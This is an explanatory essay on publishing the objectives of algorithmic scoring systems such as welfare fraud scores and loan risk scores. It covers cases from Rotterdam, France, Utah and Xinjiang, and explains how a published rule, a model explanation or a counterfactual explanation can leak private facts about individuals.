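# When revealing an AI's objective exposes sensitive judgments about people

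## What is at stake when an AI's objective is made public?

Scoring systems are computer programs that turn recorded facts about a person into a number or label, which an organisation uses to decide how to treat that person. Banks score loan applicants on how likely they are not to repay. Tax offices score returns, hospitals score patients, employers score job applicants, and some American courts score defendants before deciding on bail. The program may be a points table that a clerk could apply by hand, or a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers called parameters.

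An AI system that judges people has an objective, which is what its makers built or trained it to predict or achieve, including what it counts for or against a person. People outside the organisation often ask to see the objective because they can hardly check whether the system is sensible or fair without it. But the objective is itself a set of judgments about people. For example, publishing a list of traits that suggest fraud casts suspicion on everyone who has those traits, and it shows actual fraudsters what to hide.

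### From facts to a score

In an invented example that later sections also use, a benefits office wants to find people who claim money they are not entitled to. It cannot investigate everyone, so a program adds up points for each claimant and flags anyone with 10 or more. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a real system that scored welfare recipients on a far longer list of facts.

| Fact on file | Points | Anna's file | Anna's points |
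|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment | 2 each | one | 2 |
| Moved house in the past year | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Treatment for addiction | 8 | yes | 8 |
| Total | flag at 10 or more | | 15 |

The facts are the inputs, the points are the weights that set how much each fact counts, and 10 is the threshold. Anna scores 15, so the office flags her, although nothing in her file is fraudulent.

The weights mean little without the threshold, which is 10 points. Treatment for addiction brings 8, so a claimant who has had treatment reaches the threshold after one missed appointment. A claimant with no treatment and no recent move has to miss five. In effect, the office forgives most people four missed appointments but forgives none for someone with addiction treatment on file. This difference follows from the weights and the threshold, so it could arise without anyone at the office deciding on it.

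The table leaves out the objective. The office wants to catch fraud, but it has no direct record of who is committing it, only files from old investigations, some of which ended in a finding of fraud. If the makers chose weights that match those findings, the program predicts findings rather than fraud itself. A finding may result from a form that somebody filled in wrongly, or from investigators who used to look harder at some people than at others. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe the same substitution in policing, where arrests stand in for crimes, and in health care, where one system used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. They add that the real goal of that system may have been to cut costs. An outsider who sees only the weights cannot tell whether the makers chose a poor stand-in or pursued a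 goal that the public would reject.

Officials can debate what should matter and set the weights by hand, or they can choose a target and let a computer find the weights that best predict it in past cases. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that under the second method, people debate what to predict instead of how much a house move should count, and considerations such as how badly an applicant needs help become hard to include.

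Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, give an example of the second method that looks a lot like the benefits office's table. They used a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. The computer selected five facts for the score. Any earlier late payment adds 9 points, heavy use of available credit adds up to 15, and having eight or more credit lines and loans adds 1. A real-estate loan subtracts 1 point, and being 52 or older subtracts 2. Borrowers with 9 points or fewer have a predicted risk of 2.8%, and those with 10 to 14 points have a predicted risk of 14.0%, so a lender who accepts at most a 10% risk flags people at 10 points.

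Those weights are the ones that did best on a formula called net benefit:

net benefit = (right flags ÷ N) − (wrong flags ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here N is the number of people in the data and p is the level of risk at which the lender would act. If p is 10%, the last factor is one ninth, so nine wrong flags cancel out one right flag, while at 50% one wrong flag is enough. The training procedure combines the net benefit at ten values of p, from zero to 90%, and searches for the weights with the best total. For the benefits office, the same factor would determine how many honest claimants it is prepared to investigate to catch one cheat. That choice is as much moral as technical, and nobody could work it out from the points alone.

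De Laat (2017) notes in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that one can print out all the internal numbers of a neural network and still not learn how much each fact contributed to the result. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think organisations overstate this problem, because the designers chose the objective and the data and can disclose both, however complex the model is.

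### Four things to disclose

A demand to "open up the algorithm" could refer to several things. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg say these include the training data, the inputs, their relative influence, the objective and the source code, and they stress that each raises its own trade-offs. This section uses only four categories.

The first is the rule, meaning the criteria, weights, threshold and objective, and the code or model where they exist. For the benefits office, it is the points table, the line at 10 and a statement of what the points should predict. It contains no names. Readers can't tell what a rule does from the rule alone, because its effect also depends on the people it is applied to. Stoyanovich and Goodman, in a 2016 post on a Princeton University blog, built a ranking of American computer science departments that gave applicants' test scores a weight of 0.5, publications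 0.3 and faculty size only 0.2. Size still decided which departments came top, because departments differ greatly in size and hardly at all in test scores. Similarly, 5 points for moving house would barely matter in a town where few people move.

The training data are the old cases from which the weights were derived. For the benefits office, these would include past claimants' addresses, appointments and medical treatment, along with investigators' conclusions about each claimant. Anna may not be among them. Outsiders have a good reason to want these files, since prejudice in the old decisions can carry over into the new weights, but releasing them would expose claimants' private information. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) suggests publishing statistical summaries instead or, where suitable, an artificial dataset that preserves some features of the real one.

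An office can also release individual scores, such as "Anna, 15", with or without the rule. A list of suspected cheats would do damage even if no reader knew how the office had drawn it up.

Last comes the error profile, which is how often the system wrongly flags people and how often it wrongly clears them, overall and for each group. The usual vocabulary is a trap here. For Chi and Birbil a "positive" is a borrower who fell seriously behind, while for Cofone and Strandburg it is a decision in the person's favour, so "false positive" means nearly opposite things in the two papers. "Wrong flag" and "wrong clearance" are safer. The breakdown by group matters because an average can hide a great deal: Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is wrong 10% of the time overall but right for 97% of one group and only 65% of another. (The sums work if the second group makes up a little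 over a fifth of the people.)

Cofone and Strandburg would make organisations publish the error profile of any system that matters to society, because they think it gives cheats and competitors nothing to use. This seems right, though someone has to measure the errors first. The benefits office learns the truth only about people it investigates, so to count wrong clearances it would have to investigate some claimants the program had cleared. Cofone and Strandburg accept approximations, such as those from a close review of a sample of cases. In their view, if an organisation cannot produce even an approximation, that is itself information about its system.

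### Why outsiders want the rule

Suppose Anna's file says she moved last year, but she didn't, and the office mixed up two addresses. Without seeing the rule, she might spend weeks proving the mistake, only to bring her score from 15 points to 10, which is still a flag. Removing the missed appointment instead would leave her at 13. The addiction treatment is the only entry whose removal would be enough to clear the flag, and she needs the points table to find that out.

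Other people want to see the rule so they can check how it affects different groups, since criteria that look harmless can be biased. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch agency scored students for grant fraud on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. The unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years. Publishing the three criteria would not have proved discrimination by itself, but it would have let people ask which students tend to live near their parents.

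Disclosure also lets people question whether a fact should count at all. Even if past cases showed more fraud among people treated for addiction, a citizen could still believe that a public office should not use that fact. Stoyanovich and Goodman call such choices "hidden normative commitments", and people cannot object to commitments they do not know about. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public bodies, and many private ones, make these decisions on the public's behalf, and that an organisation that has done this carelessly or unfairly has a strong incentive to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure.

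### What release can cost

Some of the dangers are still real, including the exposure of individuals. Releasing scores or training data exposes people directly, and de Laat expects that datasets opened for inspection would soon be used for other purposes, given how many companies already trade in personal data. Releasing the rule can also help expose people, even though it names nobody. A neighbour who hears that Anna scored 15, and who has the points table, can start to work out her medical history.

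A published rule can also stigmatise a group even if no one's score is released. The benefits office's table gives 8 points for addiction treatment and 2 for a missed appointment. Anyone who reads the table, including recovering addicts, their employers and their landlords, learns that a public authority treats recovering addicts as likely cheats. De Laat, drawing on earlier work by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, worries most about race, religion and nationality, where official use of a trait as a warning sign can make people who have it more resentful and other people more suspicious of them.

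The third drawback is gaming, where people change what a system measures about them without changing what it is meant to detect. A claimant who moves house but leaves the old address on file avoids 5 points without becoming more honest. De Laat mentions tax evaders who might give less to charity once they learn that large donations attract attention. Gaming can also hurt the person who does it, such as a claimant who puts off addiction treatment to stay under the threshold.

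Writers on the subject call this mixture of benefits and new harms the transparency paradox, and they disagree about what to do.

### The main positions

Some would publish everything, so that anyone can hold the system's owners to account. De Laat starts from this position but later rejects it. Many organisations prefer to keep the rule secret, so that cheats cannot study it and rivals cannot copy it. A third option is to tell only the person judged, giving her the reasons for the decision about her and nothing about anybody else's. A fourth is to show the system to outside auditors, who examine it on everyone's behalf under conditions such as confidentiality. De Laat ends up close to this fourth option, combining full access for oversight bodies with an explanation for each person affected. Schemes that give different audiences different amounts of information are called layered disclosure.

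In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) would first ask whether anyone should score people this way at all. They hold that any system that uses machine learning to predict someone's future, and then makes decisions about that person based on the prediction, is illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids a set of common flaws.

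## What came out when scoring systems were opened or leaked?

Developers seldom volunteer the kind of evidence that Wang, Kapoor and colleagues demand, so most of what outsiders know about particular scoring systems comes from records requests, lawsuits, leaks and accidents. Sometimes outsiders got only the rule, and sometimes only records about individuals. In Rotterdam they got the rule and thousands of rows of data about real welfare recipients, which the city had meant to withhold.

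### Rotterdam's fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to decide which of its 30,000 or so welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries to examine a system of this kind. Only Rotterdam, of the dozens of cities it contacted, was willing to share its code, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

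The city released the system in stages. It first handed over the code that had trained the model, a list of the inputs and their relative importance, its own performance tests and the handbook its data scientists used. Later, facing a possible court case, it added the trained model, a file that calculates a score from any set of facts a user enters. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of histograms, bar charts showing how many people had each value of a single input, such as the number of days they had lived at their address.

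Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes how journalists inspecting the code behind the charts found real rows of the training data, each describing one person. Their figures imply roughly 13,000 people. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake, said that "this should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer. The journalists moved the rows to secure storage, restricted access to them, and consulted privacy experts and media freedom lawyers. They decided to keep the data for their analysis and delete it after publication, reasoning that European data protection law has exemptions for journalism and that a system that had sent thousands of people to fraud investigators was a matter of public interest. The city asked them to delete the data.

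The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. Besides age, gender, neighbourhood and marital status, they included the length of the person's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. The model also used caseworkers' opinions, such as comments on a person's appearance or ability to convince others.

The model ran these facts through 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a short chain of questions, such as whether the person is female, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a number. Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions each. Each new tree corrects some of the errors of the trees before it, and the model combines the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation, though on average it selected about 1,000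 people a year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes.

The files also showed that the model's objective was to identify anyone likely to have broken a rule, intentionally or not. It learned from past investigations labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", and the "fraud" label included unintentional violations.

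The journalists ran two tests on each input to find out which ones raised people's risk scores. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as the men and women in the data. Then, to test gender, they made two copies of the data, changing only gender so that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. They counted a score as high risk if it would have fallen in the top tenth of scores in the original data.

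The two tests often gave different answers. Women in the real data scored only 0.01 higher than men on average. Changing only gender widened the gap to almost 0.02, and the model flagged about 1.25 times as many people in the female copy as in the male one. Being a woman raised the score, but other facts that tend to go with being a woman partly offset the effect. For parents, the gap was larger in the real data. They appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict, but giving everyone one child with nothing else changed produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the suspicion of parents came through other facts, such as having been in a relationship.

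Language mattered more than either. About 20 inputs measured it in some way, including whether a person had met the legal Dutch language requirement for benefit recipients. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already said that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin. One input recorded which language a person spoke, using codes for 265 languages, and many people had the code "0". The city admitted it did not know what "0" meant, but people with that code were over-represented among those flagged.

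Combining traits widened the gaps. When the journalists edited the data to make everyone a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they made everyone a single Dutch man. Some of the resulting profiles, such as people over 60 with a small child, would be very rare in real life, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

None of this proves that the model was wrong about these groups. The leaked rows did not include the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels, so the journalists could not check whether the women it flagged had broken the rules less often than the men. They had only the city's overall evaluation, which found the model 50% better than picking people at random. In a random sample, investigators found a violation in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to the share of flagged people who had broken a rule, that share was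 around 32%, and about two out of three people the model flagged had done nothing wrong. Age affected the score more than anything else, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880.

Histograms could not have replaced the leaked rows, because they show one fact at a time, not how facts combine in a single person. But the journalists also built an artificial dataset that imitated the real one, and its results were mostly similar. The main difference was that men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged in the simple comparison, while the effect of gender on its own was even clearer. This suggests that the city could have supplied an artificial dataset from the start, as *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* recommends, with little loss of scrutiny.

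The accidental release was serious for the people in the data even though their names were missing, because someone who knew them might recognise them from a row with hundreds of facts about their housing, money and relationships. The city had not released anyone's score, but the journalists also had the model, so they could calculate a score for every row, and they did. They seem to have handled the data carefully, and nothing indicates that it reached anyone else. Some recipients did become publicly known, but by agreeing to talk. One was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, who described how repeated investigations had damaged her health although they found no wrongdoing.

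Rotterdam had already stopped using the system in 2021, before the journalists had the model. The city said that its own tests had found bias and that it had changed the selection of inputs four times without getting rid of it. The code contained a script for checking whether the model over-selected certain groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. After seeing the findings, Rotterdam accepted that the model was biased and concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It promised a redesigned system with "maximum transparency" but would not share details of the model it was then developing.

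It is impossible to say whether the publicity made Rotterdam more guarded, but other governments could conclude that cooperating attracts publicity they would avoid by refusing. Lighthouse Reports chose Rotterdam because the city cooperated, and said that what the city was doing was not especially novel. Cities that refused stayed out of the headlines. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers points out that ten years after Michigan launched its unemployment fraud system, lawyers there were still unsure whether they had ever seen the full algorithm. That system had a 93% error rate and had wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people.

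### Government dashboards that gave access to the records underneath

Rotterdam's mistake, publishing a page of charts that also contained the records used to draw them, is common. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2 December 2026) reported the same problem across American government. Many agencies publish statistics with Power BI, a Microsoft program for making interactive charts. Visitors see only totals, but depending on how the owner has set up the page, a technically skilled visitor can query the database behind it and get data that the charts do not display.

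Abigail Haddad, an independent data scientist, was looking for raw data on federal hiring when she found, with help from the AI model Claude, a way to access the data underlying a dashboard. She then checked other dashboards and found nearly 50 that had sensitive-looking column names and left their underlying data open to requests. The columns appeared to concern public housing residents, veterans, juveniles and crime victims, among others. These are possible exposures, because a sensitive column name does not prove that the column holds private information. FedScoop's publisher confirmed a sample of the findings without retrieving anyone's individual records. Utah and El Paso County in Texas confirmed that personal information had been accessible. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that it may have been accessible through a dashboard for a health programme serving people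 with conditions related to the September 11 attacks.

Utah's dashboard covered its lethality assessments, which are interviews that police officers must conduct with victims on domestic violence calls to judge how likely the violence is to turn deadly. News From The States' *Victims are ‘slipping through the cracks’ of Utah’s domestic violence law* (2026) describes 11 questions and says that officers are supposed to bring in a confidential advocate quickly when the answers indicate high danger. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), which counts 12 questions, covered the August 2025 launch of a state dashboard, probably the same one. By then, officers had conducted 23,000 interviews in two years, and more than 60% of the interviews had indicated potentially lethal danger.

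An officer can do an assessment like this without AI, by asking the questions and counting the answers by hand. But the result is still a judgment about a person, and exposing it is unusually dangerous. Anyone who sees even a record that someone had the interview learns that police came to that person about domestic violence, and the reader might be the abuser. But the totals on the public page helped people see how widespread the danger was without identifying anybody.

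People who viewed the underlying data would have learned very little about how well the questions work, because judging that requires knowing what happened to the victims afterwards.

Utah and El Paso County took their dashboards down and investigated. Utah found no sign that anyone had extracted the data, while El Paso County said it was notifying the people affected. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also removed its dashboard and reported no evidence of misuse. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Office of Personnel Management removed dashboards but did not say whether these had contained personal information. Microsoft says that access to the underlying data is a feature of the program, and that data owners are responsible for keeping personal information out. But Haddad argues that the design is at fault when so many agencies make the same mistake.

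### The French benefits score

Campaigners in France obtained the scoring rule but nobody's records. The national family benefits fund (Cnaf) has scored recipients of family and housing benefits since 2010, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). The scores cover households containing more than 32 million people, and the fund recalculates them every month. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained older versions of the source code after fighting for them for many months. Its *CAF* published the two versions that Cnaf used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, with a technical analysis.

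The French rule is far easier to read than Rotterdam's 500 trees. A parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale describes the arithmetic: each fact has a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program adds up the weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The method is logistic regression, and its standard conversion is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t)

where t is the total and e is about 2.718. A total of zero gives a score of 0.50. Adding a fact with the highest weight, 0.89, brings the score to 0.71. Lawyers and statisticians often express the same weight as an odds ratio, which is e raised to the power of the weight. For 0.89 this is about 2.4, so the fact multiplies the predicted odds by 2.4. A ratio below 1 lowers them.

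A person's score rose if they had a low income, were unemployed, lived on minimum benefits, lived in a poor neighbourhood or spent much of their income on rent. Working while receiving the benefit for disabled adults had one of the heaviest weights. La Quadrature du Net sees this as deliberate targeting of the poor and disabled. The code doesn't show what the officials intended, but the score's objective explains much of the pattern. Cnaf had trained the score to predict overpayments, whatever their cause, and overpayments are most common in benefits with complicated rules that depend on a household's changing income and family situation. Those benefits are mostly for people in precarious circumstances. A score that predicts mistakes under such rules will therefore be higher for poor people even if they are no less honest than anyone else.

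After the publication, anyone who worked while drawing a disability benefit could read that the state treated doing so as a warning sign, though the publication did not reveal any recipient's score.

The code gave critics something specific to challenge. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, and 10 more had joined by January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the national ombudsperson told the court that the algorithm was discriminatory. La Quadrature du Net also obtained an internal Cnaf study of how the score affected different groups.

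On 15 January 2026, the fund itself published the code of a new version, which had come into use that month. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents this as the first time the source code was available on its website. The release includes the inputs, the weights and the way the program combines them. The stated objective is to find households at risk of an overpayment of more than €600 over six months. The new version has two models, one with 17 inputs and one with 11, because France is moving to income declarations pre-filled by the state. Cnaf left out nationality, gender, address, and how often people log in or contact their benefits office. It kept income, calling the use of people's economic situation unavoidable. Another input measures how often, and by how much, claimants correct the pre-filled amounts downwards,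 which an honest person would also do after spotting a mistake.

The two sides still disagree about how much the score matters. Cnaf says that the score accounts for under 1% of the 31.5 million checks made in 2024, and that a human inspector decides whom to check. But most of those checks are automatic comparisons of data. Cnaf puts the score's share at 6.5%, or roughly 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out on documents or in person. In *Mémoire en observations*, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), quotes minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, according to which inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1% of scores because their software lists files by score. The inspector's decision therefore seems to make little difference for people near the top of that list.

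Publishing the weights also let both sides of the legal dispute over discrimination argue about actual numbers. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, a lawyer, argues that if a legally protected trait has an odds ratio above 1, the program treats people with that trait less favourably, which is direct discrimination. Anyone can now check the new version for this. Cnaf replies that it needs the facts in question to calculate benefits. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh answers that using family circumstances to work out what someone is owed is different from using them to choose whom to investigate.

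When the plaintiffs filed their observations in February 2026, Cnaf still had not published the version that the lawsuit originally challenged, which was used from 2018 until January 2026. Cnaf was also still defending secrecy in court five days after it put the new code online.

### Labels in Twitter's code

A company can also embarrass itself by publishing code on purpose. On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now called X, released much of the code that chose which posts to show its users. It withheld the training data and model parameters, partly to protect users' privacy. Within hours, readers noticed labels recording whether a post's author was a "power user", a Democrat, a Republican or the company's owner, Elon Musk ("author_is_elon").

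Many readers took this as proof that Twitter boosted its owner's posts. The company's engineers said they used the labels only for statistics, to see whether a change to the feed affected some groups more than others. The labels did appear in code for gathering statistics, which fits that account. This was a reasonable check for uneven treatment, similar in purpose to the script that Rotterdam wrote and never ran. But a reader who sees a party label in a ranking system can't tell from the label alone whether the system uses it to rank posts or only to gather statistics.

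Musk was the only individual the labels identified. The code showed that Twitter sorted some accounts by party but didn't list which ones. Musk said that he had not known about the labels and that they should not be there, and the company deleted them from the public code the same day. The deletion doesn't show outsiders whether the company still sorts people that way.

### The Aksu list

The last case involved verdicts on individual people, published to expose the authority that had made them. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch reported on a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu, a prefecture in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, which Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service had passed on. A police computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, had flagged them. It combines data from checkpoints, phones and official records, and alerts officials to anyone it identifies as suspicious.

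The reasons recorded on the list included studying the Quran without permission, travelling to countries the authorities considered sensitive, repeatedly switching off a phone and being "generally untrustworthy". Human Rights Watch concluded that the great majority of the people listed had done nothing illegal. One woman, whom it called Ms. T, was listed for links to sensitive countries because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Her entry recorded the calls to the second. A researcher rang the number and reached her sister.

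Human Rights Watch had already worked out part of the rule in 2019 by taking apart the phone app that officials used with the platform, which showed what the police were looking for. The list added evidence that they had detained people on those grounds, which no description of the criteria could have established. The exposure was still severe, because an entry gave a detained person's name and the state's accusation, and publicity could have brought reprisals against relatives. Human Rights Watch withheld Ms. T's name for that reason, and called on China to shut the platform down.

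### What leaked rules and leaked scores exposed

Anyone could learn from the French code which circumstances counted against people, but its release exposed no recipient's file. The Utah data, by contrast, could have identified victims of violence to strangers, who would have learned almost nothing from it about whether the assessment worked. Nobody can take back a victim's record once an abuser has read it, whereas Cnaf could replace its rule after the criticism and Twitter could delete a label.

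Whether something is safe to publish depends on more than whether it is a rule or a score. The Aksu list was worth publishing in some form because its entries included reasons, and because nobody could have got the same evidence by asking the Chinese government. Even there, the public needed the reasons and the pattern far more than the names. The difficulty in Rotterdam was different. A model and a set of nameless rows can each look fairly harmless, but anyone who has both can calculate scores.

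The public did not get a full error profile in any of these cases. Lighthouse Reports had the Rotterdam model's overall performance but could not break it down by group. The French study compared how often different groups appeared among the top 5% of scores, not how often the score wrongly flagged them. Critics could therefore show that both systems concentrated suspicion on poor people, but not how much of that suspicion was mistaken.

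## How can a published rule expose a person whose score was never published?

The French benefits fund published its weights without exposing any recipient's file. But people already know a good deal about their neighbours, relatives and tenants, and a published rule can help them work out the rest. The invented benefits office's points table is short enough to work through by hand as an example.

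### Working forwards and backwards from the points table

Suppose the office publishes its table (2 points for each missed appointment, 5 for a recent move, 8 for addiction treatment, a flag at 10) but keeps every score confidential. Anna's former partner knows all three facts about her, so he can add up her points and see that the office has flagged her as a possible fraudster. Keeping scores confidential only protects people from those who don't know the inputs. The risk is greater with a short rule like this one, because plenty of people could know three facts about another person but hardly anyone could know all 315 of Rotterdam's inputs.

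Anna's neighbour knows about the missed appointment and the move, but not about the treatment. He then hears that the office flagged her. The two facts he knows come to 7 points, which is below the 10 needed for a flag, and the only other item in the table is addiction treatment. He works out that she has had that treatment, though neither Anna nor the office told him.

This works only because he knows exactly how many appointments she missed. If she had missed three, those and the move would have come to 11, and he could have learned nothing about treatment from the flag. A neighbour who knew about the move but not the appointments could make a good guess, though he couldn't be certain. Suppose 5% of claimants have had treatment, 2% have missed three or more appointments, and the two are unrelated. Among people who have moved, the office flags everyone in either group, or 6.9%. People who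 have had treatment make up 5 of those 6.9 percentage points, so the flag raises the neighbour's estimate of the chance that she has had treatment from 5% to 72%.

Exact scores reveal more than flags do. Moving adds 5 points, the only odd value in the table, so anyone with an odd score must have moved. A score of 15 leaves two possibilities: treatment and one missed appointment, or no treatment and five missed appointments.

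### When the missing fact is certain

Sonna, Grastien and Benn (2025), in *Beyond Verification*, give a general condition for this kind of leak. They divide the facts about a person x into open facts, which an observer can see, and private ones, which include a sensitive fact. They write the open facts as x_O, the sensitive fact as x[s] and the decision as Δ(x). The decision leaks the sensitive fact if, for every possible person x′,

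x′_O = x_O and Δ(x′) = Δ(x) ⇒ x′[s] = x[s]

An observer can be certain of a person's sensitive fact only if everyone with the same open facts and the same decision shares it. Anna's case meets this condition because, under the points table, the office would not flag someone who had moved and missed one appointment but had no treatment. An observer who knows the table and Anna's open facts can therefore infer from her flag that she had treatment.

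The paper's example is a pay supplement for university tutors. PhD students get it if they are experienced or work extra hours, and anyone who is sick gets it too. Observers can see whether a tutor is experienced and whether they are a PhD student. If a tutor who isn't a PhD student gets the supplement, observers know that the tutor is sick. But if a PhD student gets it only because she is sick, her illness stays private, because observers can't tell her apart from a healthy, inexperienced PhD student who works extra hours.

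The condition covers only certainty, so the neighbour's 72% guess would not count as a leak. Sonna and colleagues also assume that the facts are independent, so an open fact gives no evidence about a private one. Facts in real files are rarely independent, as Rotterdam's 20 or so language inputs showed.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Sometimes a person's presence in the training data is secret. The benefits office trains its system on past fraud investigations, so anyone who can show that Anna's record is in the training data has shown that the office once investigated her.

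A membership inference attack tests whether a person's record was among those a model learned from. The attacker needs the person's facts and either a published copy of the model or a way to query it. Complex models tend to memorise some of the cases they learned from (overfitting), and they are usually more confident about those cases than about new ones. The attacker enters Anna's record and checks whether the model is unusually confident about it. The attack is more likely to work on a large neural network than on a points table, whose three weights can hold almost nothing about any one person.

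Explanations of individual decisions give the attacker another signal. A common kind of explanation is a list of numbers, one for each fact, showing how much that fact influenced the decision. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether such a list is enough to identify members of the training data. They mainly studied gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if each fact changed slightly. Training tends to push the dividing line between decisions away from the training cases. Small changes to those cases therefore make little difference, and the numbers in the explanation are all small. The attack measures how much the numbers vary:

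variation = (v₁ − v̄)² + (v₂ − v̄)² + … + (vₙ − v̄)²

Here v₁ to vₙ are the numbers in the explanation and v̄ is their average. If the variation is below a cut-off, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data. To find a good cut-off, the attacker trains similar models on similar data and tests different cut-offs on them.

The researchers used six datasets: shopping records, Texas hospital stays, diabetic patients, census records and two image collections. For each dataset, they trained four models on separate samples, attacked all four, and repeated this 25 times, for a total of 100 attacks. Half of the records they tested were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

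The attack worked on the shopping records and the Texas hospital stays, but did no better than guessing on the diabetic patients and the census records. Overfitting explains most of the difference. The Texas model was 98% accurate on its training cases but only 52% accurate on new ones. For the shopping model, the figures were 100% and 75%. The census model was 85% accurate on both, so it had memorised very little. The image models had also overfitted, but the attack failed on them because their explanations varied so much from one picture to the next.

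An explanation adds little if the attacker can also see how confident the model is, because attacks that combined the two did no better than the stronger one alone. Explanations help the attacker more when an organisation sends people only a decision and the reasons for it. Two types of explanation, LIME and SmoothGrad, did not help the attacker beat guessing. Both query the model on many altered copies of a record, and Shokri and colleagues suspect the attacks failed because those copies are unrealistic, which may also make the explanations less accurate.

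Explanations that show past cases leak far more. Some systems justify a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. The attacker can enter Anna's record, and if the system returns it, she was certainly in the training data. Shokri and colleagues tried this with 2,000 records of diabetic patients, and the table gives the percentage of each group whose own record came back.

| Group | Share of the data | 1 case shown | 5 cases shown | 10 cases shown |
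|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Caucasian | 75% | 32% | 62% | 74% |
| Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| Children up to 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

The youngest group has only about four children in each run, so the 100% is a rough figure. Small groups are not always the most exposed. In the census data, which the model used to predict income, only 1% of people under 20 got their own record back when the system showed five cases, compared with 21% of everyone. Almost all the people under 20 had low incomes, so no single one had much influence on the model. The people most at risk seem to be those whose cases are hard to predict from everyone else's.

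Attacks have become stronger since then. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies that use explanations to attack models or the people in their data. In one, by Liu and colleagues, the attacker alters the parts of an image that the explanation marks as important or unimportant and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Given one random member and one random non-member, the attacker can tell which is which more than nine times out of ten. The attack works on one of the image collections where the 2019 attack failed. However, a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

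When Liu and colleagues set the attack to wrongly flag one in 1,000 non-members as members, it correctly flagged between 2.2% and 3.7% of members. If half the people an attacker tests are members, that means 22 to 37 correct flags for every wrong one, which is a serious leak. But if only 1,000 of 100,000 people tested are members, the attack would correctly flag 22 to 37 people and wrongly flag about 99.

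An organisation with a complicated model might prefer to publish a simpler, readable model that imitates it. Oksuz and colleagues cite evidence that the imitation can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original does. The organisation also can't take the simpler model back once people have copies.

### "You would have passed if..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Anna's might be that the office would have cleared her if she had not been treated for addiction. Such an explanation is easy to understand and useful to her, but some ways of producing one expose other people.

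One way to explain a decision is to search the files for a similar person who got the other decision. Suppose the benefits office's files also contain age, job and street. The software looks for a cleared claimant who resembles Anna, and tells her that she would have passed if she had been a 41-year-old roofer on Mill Street who had moved and missed two appointments. That adds up to 9 points, so the explanation is correct. But only one roofer lives on Mill Street, so Anna now knows that he claims benefits and missed two appointments, even though the office never published anything about him.

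Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, call this an explanation linkage attack. As a defence, they make explanations k-anonymous, so that each one fits at least k people. The office could describe a building worker in his forties in the north of the city who had moved and missed one to three appointments. This makes the explanation somewhat less accurate, because a person with three missed appointments and a move has 11 points and would not have passed. Goethals and colleagues introduce a measure called pureness to check whether the blurred explanations are still valid. They found that blurring only the explanations gives better results than blurring the whole dataset first.

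Blurring a description doesn't hide a fact that is true of everyone who fits it. All the building workers who fit this description have missed at least one appointment, so anyone who recognises the roofer still learns that he has missed one.

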